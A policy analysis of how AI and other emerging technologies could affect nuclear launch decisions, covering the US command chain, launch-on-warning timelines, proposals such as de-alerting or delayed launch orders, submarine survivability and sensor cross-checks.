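# Reforming nuclear command and decision structures to reduce escalation risk from AI and other emerging technologies

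## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response, and transmit or withhold orders. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) runs some version of this system. Most publish very little about it, and the United States has published the most. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the American network, which must keep working during and after an attack.

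Automation in these systems dates back to at least the 1950s, when the United States began to build SAGE, an air-defence network whose computers turned radar returns into tracks of approaching bombers. By the 1970s, US satellites were automatically detecting missile plumes against the infrared background. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts this history and argues that the safest role for present-day AI is far harder to judge because it is so much faster and broader in scope than earlier automation.

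Defence planners class AI, hypersonic missiles, cyber tools and anti-satellite weapons among the emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), which are new technologies they expect to change military operations substantially. The worry about AI in particular is that a false or misleading output, or a mistake by someone who relied on one, could push a crisis toward nuclear use. Addressing such errors depends partly on better software and partly on the structure around it. Whether anyone has the chance to notice an AI error depends on how many minutes a leader has, who else sees the data, who can refuse, and which networks carry both nuclear and ordinary traffic.

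### From sensor to launch crew

Suppose that, during a crisis in Europe, American infrared satellites detect heat that looks like several rocket motors burning. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England should pick up the objects once they rise above the horizon. Software sorts the data first, because the raw returns contain more clutter than people could work through unaided. Officers then make the attack assessment, judging from the sensor data whether an attack is under way, how large it is and where it is heading.

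That judgement goes up the chain of command through a series of secure conference calls. Participants in the early calls assess the warning data, and the process can stop there, as it did in 1979 after a training tape set off a false alarm at the North American air-defence command. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details of the launch and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The calls link the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Hays describes each call as scripted, so that information moves quickly and someone records the decisions. The whole process may have to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for a missile from another continent, or a few minutes for one from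 a submarine offshore.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase that holds war plans and communication equipment. The president can choose a prepared strike, choose an option that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis, or hold off. The US government is deliberately vague about whether it would launch before enemy missiles land, after the first detonations, or only after the whole attack is over. (Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a launch after the first warheads have detonated; US officials often use it for a launch before any have landed.) The president may ask for military advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, the advisers must then transmit and implement the order.

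The president then authenticates the order by proving his or her identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. It goes out simultaneously by radio, satellite and very-low-frequency signals that reach submarines under water. Crews verify the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm and act, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most of the weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised command.

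Hays stresses that people check one another at every critical point in this sequence. Before the president's choice, they check whether there is an attack; afterwards, they mostly check whether the order came from the president. A launch crew can verify its codes perfectly without learning whether the satellites were right. If a false warning or misleading advice reaches the president undetected, far fewer checks remain that could catch it.

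### The other eight states

Less public information is available about countries other than the United States. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, describes the political commitments. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop, meaning that nuclear weapons cannot be used without a human decision. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year, and China joined the United States in a shorter statement in 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary that draws on a study of Chinese procurement, is a useful source on the Chinese military.

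| State | Who can order nuclear use | Public record on AI in nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, under the doctrine of 2024; the Soviet-era Perimeter system exists for retaliation if the leadership dies | Very little |
| China | The chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers | 2024 statement with the United States on human control; no nuclear-decision projects among more than 9,000 published military requests for AI |
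| France | The president | 2022 pledge of human control |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister, who also leaves sealed letters for submarine captains in case all contact is lost | 2022 pledge of human control |
| India | A political council under the prime minister, according to the government's 2003 statement of doctrine | Very little |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Very little |
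| Israel | No published procedure; the government does not acknowledge the arsenal | Very little |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, under a 2022 law that also provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | Very little |

Formal launch authority is only a small part of what matters for AI. The table does not show how sensor data reach these leaders, how many people see them on the way, or how long anyone has to object. Conclusions about the American chain of command may therefore apply fairly well to Britain or France but hardly at all to North Korea.

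### Always and never

In each of these systems, the weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call measures that serve the first requirement positive control and those that serve the second negative control. A safeguard that strengthens one usually weakens the other to some degree.

The two-person rule reduces the risk of a wrongful launch but increases the risk that a valid order goes unexecuted. Let *p* be the probability that an operator acts without a valid order, and *q* the probability that an operator fails to act on a valid one. With a single operator, these are the probabilities of a wrongful launch and a failed launch. If two operators must act together and their errors are independent, a wrongful launch requires both to err, which has probability *p*². A failed launch requires only one of them to fail, which has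 probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², or roughly 2*q* when *q* is small. If *p* and *q* were both 1 in 100, for illustration, the rule would cut the risk of a wrongful launch to 1 in 10,000 and nearly double the risk of a failed launch.

Designers can recover some of the "always" by adding crews, radio links and alternative command posts, though each addition is one more place where something can go wrong. The *p*² figure holds only if the errors are independent. Two officers who read the same AI-generated display can make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case the second officer adds very little protection. Testing the software and the people separately does not reveal this problem.

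The same tension exists in the rest of the chain. A warning system with a low alarm threshold catches more real launches but also raises more false alarms over solar reflections. Permissive action links protect the "never" side partly by slowing things down, as their designers intended, and Hays points out that AI tuned for speed could reduce that delay. AI can also help both sides. A better classifier might reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, and software that detects forged messages would make unauthorised use harder without delaying a genuine order. An intruder who corrupted that software would weaken both sides.

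### How a crisis becomes nuclear

A failure of "never" can occur without a malfunction. Escalation is deliberate when a government crosses a threshold on purpose and understands how the other side will take it. It is inadvertent when the government acts on purpose but neither intends nor foresees the escalatory effect. For instance, it might bomb a radar that it believes is part of ordinary air defence but that also serves nuclear warning. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority chose the act, because equipment failed or a unit fired without orders.

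A launch in response to a false alarm is inadvertent, though people often call it accidental nuclear war. Everyone in the chain acts intentionally, but the leader believes that war has already begun and does not mean to start one. The distinction matters for reform because locks and codes guard against unauthorised launches but cannot prevent an authorised launch on false grounds. AI errors can also lead to deliberate escalation, since a leader who trusts a faulty forecast that the adversary will back down may escalate knowingly.

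Whether new technology makes any of this more likely overall is less obvious than it sounds. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, looked at EDTs in combination, because earlier work had tended to take them one at a time. They started from a regional conventional war, which they regard as the likeliest road to a nuclear one, and followed it through five decisions:

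- whether to send nuclear signals or respond to them
- whether to cross the nuclear threshold with a limited strike
- whether and how to respond to an adversary's limited strike
- whether to widen the initial attacks
- whether to go to all-out nuclear war

At each point, the study examined how emerging and disruptive technologies might change the leader's understanding of the situation, ability to deliberate and control over the forces, as well as the apparent benefits, risks and feasibility of each option. It found that a given combination of these technologies could trigger nuclear use in some scenarios and encourage restraint in others. The effect could also change during a war, since some capabilities work only once and others wear down with use.

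In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If its intelligence were slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying the launcher. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it faster, and planners could take that target off the nuclear list. Washington sees this as a step toward restraint, but the country that owns the launcher may see it as a threat to its ability to retaliate and a reason to fire early.

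Durkalec and colleagues illustrate the possible rewards and risks of emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). Their work gives good reason to doubt that EDTs push in only one direction, but it doesn't estimate how often they would push each way. They add that political, moral and emotional factors may outweigh technology in a range of cases. They start from the premise that nuclear decisions are most likely to arise out of conventional wars. If so, AI that armed forces buy for conventional wars is part of the nuclear problem even if no one connects it to a nuclear system.

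### What the AI would be doing

"AI in nuclear command" covers software with very different jobs, and the errors differ accordingly.

Classifiers take sensor data, such as an infrared image or a radar track, and return a label or score indicating whether it shows a missile, an aircraft, debris or glare. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and others are exploring AI that combines readings from several sensors. A classifier error introduces a wrong label near the start of the decision chain, but officers can often check it against another instrument's readings.

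Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. They fit most naturally in decision support, meaning software that summarises information, predicts an adversary's behaviour or proposes options to a human who decides. Vaddi suggested to ChinaTalk that a leading model might merge intelligence faster than people can, and might recommend dropping targets that matter less to the president's aims or that earlier strikes have already destroyed. Saving a few minutes this way could be valuable. But a bad summary is harder to spot than a bad label, because it may read well while omitting the one sentence in which an analyst expressed doubt, and there is no equivalent of a second radar to check it against.

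AI agents act to achieve a goal without waiting for a person to approve each step. In NC3, their obvious use is on the communications networks. Hays describes work at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on autonomous agents for cyber defence, and sees a role for AI that could detect jamming or intrusion and reroute traffic faster than any operator. Because agents act directly on the network, their mistakes can disrupt it. If an agent mistook genuine command traffic for an attack, it could cut the link before anyone had read the log.

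One product can combine these functions. A language model that summarises a classifier's output inherits the classifier's errors and can add its own, and the person reading the summary may have no way of telling which system produced a given error.

### How far adoption has gone

American officials do not claim to be keeping AI out of NC3. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI throughout the system, with great benefits for early warning, but wants to reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 similarly states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action.

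It is harder to establish how much AI nuclear command systems already use. The Institute for Security and Technology's technical primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), includes decades of automation in its account and expects the use of machine learning to keep growing. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could change how they process, verify and present information. Hays found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points, although STRATCOM had begun to explore how AI might speed up human decisions.

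In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said the same month that his command was using AI to speed up planning for routes and equipment, but would be "very deliberate" on nuclear capabilities and keep a human in the loop, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check his account. He has also listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of the current nuclear modernisation, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*,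 an article in a trade newsletter.

A "back seat" for AI is reassuring only up to a point. Intelligence analysis is one of the Pentagon's priorities for AI, and a president would be briefed on intelligence in a nuclear crisis. Nuclear and other uses of AI are therefore much harder to separate in a briefing than on an organisation chart.

AI Frontiers makes the fullest case that governments will not hand nuclear decisions to machines. A system making those decisions would have to withstand manipulated data from an opponent, which has proved very difficult to achieve, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less willing to than elected leaders. Armed forces want AI for fast, repetitive work, such as finding thousands of moving targets and checking whether each strike succeeded.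 But nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen long in advance, so there is little pressure to automate them. The Chinese procurement study found no nuclear-decision projects among roughly 9,000 requests, which is consistent with this argument.

This argument is persuasive against the idea of an automated launch but weaker for the rest of the chain. Published procurement requests are unlikely to reveal a secret nuclear programme. Warning software can learn from test launches, even if nobody has data on nuclear war. Vaddi's examples of mobile launchers and half-destroyed target lists show that nuclear planners face the kind of moving-target problems that attract armed forces to AI. AI can also influence a leader who keeps full authority but reads a summary written by a model. The commentary accepts much of this, and argues that AI is already making humans more likely to choose nuclear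 war, through arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave less time to respond.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* disputes the reassuring picture more directly. It infers from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering nuclear operations through "left of launch" work, which means predicting that an adversary is about to fire and disabling the missiles first. The evidence is only suggestive, and the 2014 memo that the article gives as the first public use of the term concerned missile defence and predates current AI systems. But AI could plausibly enter nuclear operations this way, and a ban on automated launch would not prevent it, because the AI's prediction would come before any launch decision and might be the reason for one.

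It is therefore useful to assess each link in the chain separately, asking whether an AI-driven error can enter there, whether someone can catch it in time, and whether anyone can reverse its effect. A mislabelled plume can enter easily, but officers may have a few minutes and another sensor to catch it, and no one has done anything irreversible by then. A slanted summary in the president's conference can enter just as easily and is much harder to catch. Once the order has gone out, whether its effect can be reversed depends on the weapon. Commanders can recall a bomber in flight, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

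## Decision time and the option to launch on warning

No one can call back an intercontinental missile, so it matters how early in an attack a leader may fire one. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* defines launch on warning as firing while enemy missiles are in flight and before any of their warheads has exploded. Firing before the enemy has launched anything would be a first strike. A leader who waits for the first explosion has physical proof of an attack, though hundreds of warheads may still be on their way to other targets. Riding out an attack means letting all of it land and then deciding what to do with the forces that remain.

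US officials usually use "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, but Russian specialists commonly use it to mean a strike made after explosions on their territory. The two governments could therefore agree to give up "launch under attack" and mean different things.

A missile is on high alert if its crew could fire it within minutes of an order. Silo-based missiles have to be on high alert for a leader to launch them on warning, but a submarine crew can be just as ready and still wait days to fire. A government could therefore give up launch on warning without making any missile less ready.

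### Which states keep the option

The United States openly keeps the option to launch on warning. The Biden administration said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that the country maintains the capability to launch during a nuclear attack but does not rely on it for a credible response, as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (2024). Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that current policy also lets the president ride out an attack.

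The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that Russia's 2024 doctrine permits nuclear use on "reliable information" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) notes that another condition is verified information about a mass launch of "aerospace attack systems", a much wider category than ballistic missiles. These conditions are good evidence that Moscow wants the option to launch on warning, but they don't establish that it plans to fire before impact.

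Most of the public evidence on China comes from the Pentagon. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably made progress toward an "early warning counterstrike", which it likened to launch on warning. Erickson (2025), summarising the report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles. The Washington Times (2025) adds that Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, as such a counterstrike would require. This evidence of China's capabilities reveals little about what Chinese leaders have ordered, and the assessment comes from a rival military.

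Britain and France have no silo-based missiles to launch before an attack destroys them. There is little public evidence that India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea has the satellite warning needed to launch on warning.

### Counting the minutes

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of American launch procedures, worked out the sequence for a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

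| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander describes the threat, the options and their likely death tolls, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
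| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and authenticates; the Pentagon's command centre sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The leader's decision time is the time before impact minus the time the other steps take. Suppose the first warheads land at minute 27. If the briefing ends at minute 10, sending and checking the order takes five minutes, and getting the missiles out of the silos takes another five, the leader has 27 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 7 minutes to decide.

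A president who waited for radar confirmation could have less than seven minutes to decide. Confirmation may not arrive until minute 15, which would leave only two minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an illustrated timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a similar figure of "at best 2-3 minutes". Advisers may not help much. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

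By von Hippel's figures, a submarine missile takes about half as long to arrive as an ICBM. With a 15-minute flight and the same steps, the president would have 15 − 10 − 5 − 5 = −5 minutes to decide. The deadline for a decision would fall at minute 5, while staff were still dialling people in. An attacker might instead aim submarine missiles at Washington and use its ICBMs against the silos. The silo missiles would still have until minute 27, but the president would have to get an order out by minute 15. Authentication and transmission take about three minutes, which would leave two minutes to decide after the briefing. A missile fired on a low path from close to the coast would leave even less time, and Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection.

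Hypersonic weapons shorten decision time less than their name suggests. The warhead of an ordinary ICBM already travels at hypersonic speed, and satellites can still see the plume of a rocket that launches a glide vehicle. But a glider flies lower, so ground radars see it later, and it can turn, so nobody can be sure where it is going. If radar confirmation slipped from minute 15 to minute 20, it would come after the president's deadline in Blair's timeline. In *Strategic Technologies*, a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, Borrie lists short reaction time among the concerns about gliders, along with ambiguity about the target and about whether the payload is nuclear. Over intercontinental distances, the ambiguity seems a bigger problem than the reaction time. At shorter ranges, flight times may be too brief to resolve it.

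### The argument for giving it up

The case against launch on warning in an age of AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Short deadlines make leaders depend on automated assessments of the warning data.
2. That dependence lowers the chance that anyone catches an error.
3. A leader cannot recall a missile launched in error.
4. Enough forces would survive an attack to retaliate, so a prompt launch is unnecessary.
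5. Nuclear-armed states should therefore give up the option.

Warning officers would depend on software even with unlimited time, but the deadline takes away their chance to check it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at a US Space Force base in 2028 who used to compare each alarm with the raw data. New machine-learning tools hide those data from him, and he has less than two minutes to report. Real crews have faced similar time pressure. According to Blair, as quoted by von Hippel, the crews in two of the most frightening false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the warning when the protocol allowed three, and were fired for it.

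Only some nuclear decisions face this time pressure. A Congressional Research Service (2021) primer points out that a war might grow out of a conflict in Europe or begin with a smaller attack, and that the president always had options other than a massive response in under 30 minutes. The claim about dependence therefore holds for a sudden warning of a large attack but is much weaker for a war that builds up over weeks.

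The design of a warning system partly determines whether dependence on it hides errors. Software that compares sensors might detect an inconsistency that a tired officer would miss. But Falcone and colleagues argue that, for nearly all the time it is in service, a warning system correctly reports that there is no attack. This builds trust in the system without testing whether it would recognise a real attack or an unfamiliar missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, where presenters were more worried about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people could check without time pressure. Launch on warning requires a rapid decision, so AI outputs that support it belong to the more worrying group.

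A missile launch is irreversible partly by design. The United States fits its test missiles with explosive charges that can break up a booster that veers off course, but leaves them off armed missiles because an enemy might obtain the destruct code. Von Hippel thinks designers could make that risk negligible. But the charges work on the booster during powered flight, so they would give a president at most a few extra minutes to reverse the decision.

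Most of the disagreement is over whether prompt launch is necessary. The option dates from a fear in the 1970s that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. Soviet archives later showed that the missiles were still not accurate enough to do this in 1991, though this doesn't show what Russian missiles can do today. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. More importantly, the United States also has about 1,000 warheads at sea. In Blair's timeline, the submarines don't start firing until after Russian warheads have begun to land, so the minute-17 deadline applies only to the silo missiles.

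The option to launch on warning also lets the president order retaliation before an attack can disable the command system. This is a harder objection to giving up the option than silo vulnerability, because surviving weapons are no use if nobody can order their launch. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair called launch on warning infeasible and unsafe, but also wrote that retaliation after an attack "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system". The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* is more reassuring. It recalls that the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that massive retaliation would follow a Soviet first strike, although the strike might make it less coherent. Retaliation probably only has to be devastating to deter an attack, even if it is not coherent. But that assessment is 40 years old and predates modern cyber weapons.

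The option to launch on warning could still help to deter an attack even if it is unnecessary for retaliation. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, argues that an enemy facing a possible launch on warning could use thousands of warheads on empty silos and gain nothing. He adds that launch centres can send orders that inhibit a launch, and that the Air Force regularly looks for ways an unauthorised launch could happen. In *The Author Responds* (2024), von Hippel replies that his subject was an authorised launch on a false warning, which those safeguards don't address. He also argues that if 1,000 warheads at sea are not enough to deter an attack, adding a launch-on-warning policy for ICBMs will not deter it either.

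The dispute depends on two probabilities: *m*, the yearly chance that keeping the option leads to a mistaken launch, and *d*, the amount by which dropping it would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate attack. If either event would lead to a nuclear war of similar size, giving up the option is better whenever *m* is greater than *d*. Nobody has measured either number. Even a small *m* matters because the risk accumulates. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, illustrates this with an assumed risk of 1 per cent a year, which over 30 years comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Given von Hippel's reply, it is hard to see how *d* could be large for the United States unless an attacker believed it could paralyse the command system. That possibility supports spending money on command posts that can survive an attack, but only weakly supports relying on a decision made in seven minutes.

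Von Hippel argues that the option has lasted because STRATCOM put covering targets first. He quotes General George Lee Butler, its first commander, who said that planners had to guarantee the destruction of 80 per cent of an adversary's nuclear forces and found that they couldn't if the president waited. They therefore built a process that pushed the president toward launching early. A White House military aide had already complained in 1979 that the US missiles would hit only empty Soviet silos.

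### Minutes from AI or hours from policy

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* argues this because AI could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other intelligence. Blair's timeline gives a rough upper limit on the time AI could save after a launch. Software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, and much of the five-minute conference step is spent finding people. If AI eliminated both the three-minute initial assessment and the one-minute briefing, the president would have eleven minutes instead of seven.

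Those four minutes would be taken from the officers who are supposed to catch a mistake. A more realistic system would keep those officers and save perhaps a minute or two. That saving could also disappear if the adversary sped up in response or commanders came to expect quicker decisions. Participants in the federation's workshop raised this worry, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement.

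Waiting for the first explosion would move the president's deadline from minute 17 to at least minute 27, and would show whether the attack was real. Riding out the attack or delaying the response could add hours, or in some cases days. A three-hour delay is 45 times the four minutes gained in the generous AI case, and it doesn't require trusting a new classifier. The workshop's report recommends asking, before adopting AI, whether changes to doctrine could achieve the same benefit at lower risk. It found no agreed American guidance for making that comparison.

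### Four proposals

**Removing the option from war plans** would mean that STRATCOM deletes the strike options that depend on firing before impact, and trains presidents and crews to expect a decision after an attack has landed. Science for Peace calls its version "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation" and says that it requires neither verification nor a matching step by the other side. That makes sense, since a country that reduces its own mistakes benefits even if its rival does nothing. The weakness is that the missiles remain ready, so a frightened president could still ask for a prompt launch, and officers who had stopped rehearsing one might carry it out badly.

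In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Admiral James Winnefeld, a former head of the North American air-defence command, proposed giving a president warned of a nuclear attack an option between launching immediately and doing nothing. The president could order a strike that would begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had already taken off and any ICBMs that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president. A president who survived could also change the response based on what had been hit.

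A delayed launch order answers the objection about losing the leadership better than waiting does, because the order already exists when the warheads land. Winnefeld says that a wrongful strike would require a false warning, a launch order, and the loss of either the whole command system or the president with no successor at hand. He considers that combination extremely unlikely. He would still allow an immediate launch when an attack is certain, whereas Falcone and colleagues want delayed decisions to replace launch under attack. They also admit that an adversary might feed a convincing false signal into several systems and then disrupt communications, so that the false warning and the failure to cancel would have the same cause.

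Another difficulty is that a cancellable order is easier to give. Suppose that a president facing a false alarm would order an immediate launch 5 per cent of the time but a delayed one 50 per cent of the time. The delayed order is then safer only if cancellation fails less than one time in ten. American communications would probably do much better than that in peacetime, because a false alarm destroys nothing. It's less clear that they would during a conventional war that had already damaged satellites and radio stations. Dumbacher expects problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies to make military adoption unlikely, though she doesn't explain what those problems are.

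Taking missiles off high alert, or de-alerting, adds a physical step before anyone can launch them. Common Dreams (2015) reported a Union of Concerned Scientists proposal to use the safety switch in each silo, which already prevents a launch while maintenance workers are there. Someone would have to reverse the switches before the missiles could be launched, so a false alarm could not trigger a launch within half an hour. Unlike a change to the war plans, this step would also protect against accidental and unauthorised launches. According to von Hippel's *Biden should end the launch-on-warning option* (2021), George W. Bush and Barack Obama both came into office proposing to take ICBMs off high alert. Bush didn't act on the idea, and Obama dropped it when US Strategic Command opposed it.

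The usual objection to de-alerting is that a crisis could start a race to return to alert. Each side might fear that the other would finish first and strike while its own missiles were still switched off. Switching them back on could also look like preparation for an attack. The danger depends on how much a country would lose by coming second. The United States has most of its deterrent at sea, so it could leave the switched-off missiles as they were and lose little. A state that depended on its silos would have a much stronger reason to hurry, so a treaty under which every country de-alerted in the same way could make some crises worse. De-alerting works best alongside a decision to stop planning for prompt launch. In 2016, more than 90 American scientists asked Obama for both, as Gronlund reported in *Top Scientists Call for Obama to Take Nuclear Missiles off Hair-Trigger Alert* (2016).

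**Retiring silo-based missiles.** After decades of failed efforts to end launch on warning, von Hippel has concluded that the Pentagon will not give up the option while it has missiles that depend on it. Without missiles in silos, a president would not risk losing ICBMs by waiting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US ICBMs Are Superfluous and Increase the Risk of Mistaken Nuclear War* makes a similar case, with support from former defence secretary William Perry. Von Hippel would keep bombers ready to take off on warning, since their crews can turn back.

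Defenders of ICBMs reply that the missiles insure against a technical failure in the other forces. Winnefeld holds this view even though his proposal would reduce the need to launch them quickly. The National Interest's *Deterrence Assurance* also rejects the premise that the United States relies on launch on warning, and puts ICBMs at roughly 60 per cent of the country's warheads on alert. But if the country doesn't rely on prompt launch, it can drop the option and keep the missiles as insurance. Retiring the missiles is therefore a larger step than the warning problem requires. The main advantage of retiring them is that a later president couldn't easily reverse it.

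A smaller change has already helped. After its 2010 review, the Obama administration cut each Minuteman missile from three warheads to one, so an attacker would need to use more than one warhead, on average, to destroy each American one. That made the silos less attractive targets and gave a president more reason to wait before launching. In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a plan to put the extra warheads back faster.

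### Could AI find the forces that are supposed to survive?

All four proposals depend on submarines and, for some countries, on mobile launchers. AI might make both easier to find by detecting faint signals in satellite images and undersea sensor data.

The two former officials interviewed by ChinaTalk disagree about how soon new sensors could expose submarines. McGuire doubts that vessels hundreds of feet long can stay hidden from the sensors now in development, and would not count on this over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, and expects navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. Even so, he suggests that a 10 per cent increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its forces. Neither offers measurements, and governments would classify the best ones.

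Finding one submarine is much easier than finding all of them at once. Suppose ten American submarines are at sea, sharing von Hippel's 1,000 warheads, and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of locating each. The chance of locating all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of locating each were 90 per cent, the chance of locating all ten would be 35 per cent. Any submarine that escaped would carry about 100 warheads. The attacker would also have to track each submarine until a weapon reached it. But the independence assumption is optimistic for the United States, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose the whole class.

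This supports giving up launch on warning in the United States now and reviewing that decision if submarine detection improves. Better detection would also affect the silo debate, since a country that feared for its submarines would want another force as insurance. But it wouldn't make the warning data any more reliable. Quieter submarines, more varied forces and stronger command links would be better responses than launch on warning, because they all improve the odds of retaliation without requiring a decision in seven minutes.

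China is in a weaker position. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop described its missile submarines as louder and easier to find, and thought that American AI could threaten its mobile launchers by improving image detection. China might use AI to track American sensors and hide from them. But Chinese leaders could prepare for their launchers becoming vulnerable without waiting for proof. War on the Rocks counts 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles and describes early-warning satellites and Russian assistance as signs of a move toward launch on warning. American progress in tracking could therefore push China toward launch on warning, which reformers want the United States to abandon.

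A mutual promise to leave each other's submarines alone would ease that pressure. Vaddi can imagine governments discussing one in calmer times, but he points out that American strategy includes attacking an adversary's nuclear forces in a war. He therefore expects Washington to want the best tracking technology it can get.

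## Warning information and how errors pass through it

Extra time helps a leader only if someone can use it to find out whether a warning is true. Tactical warning comes from satellites and radars and indicates that missiles are already flying. Strategic warning indicates that an adversary is preparing to attack. It can come days or weeks earlier, from signs such as submarines leaving port, bombers moving to spare airfields or officials opening their shelters.

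Strategic warning is harder to get right than tactical warning, because signs of a planned attack also fit an exercise, a bluff or a precaution by a government that fears being attacked. Tactical warning has a smaller version of this problem. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. American sensors detected them correctly, but the projected path of one looked unusual, so officers convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists it among four such conferences in 1979 and 1980.

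Detecting a launch is a different task from judging its purpose. Agahi expects that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat. Russian officers had to make that judgment in 1995, when their radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main protection against a false tactical warning is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a burning rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but there is no missile for a radar to track. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system.

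Officers need this cross-check because the sensors have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine calls about harmless readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America.

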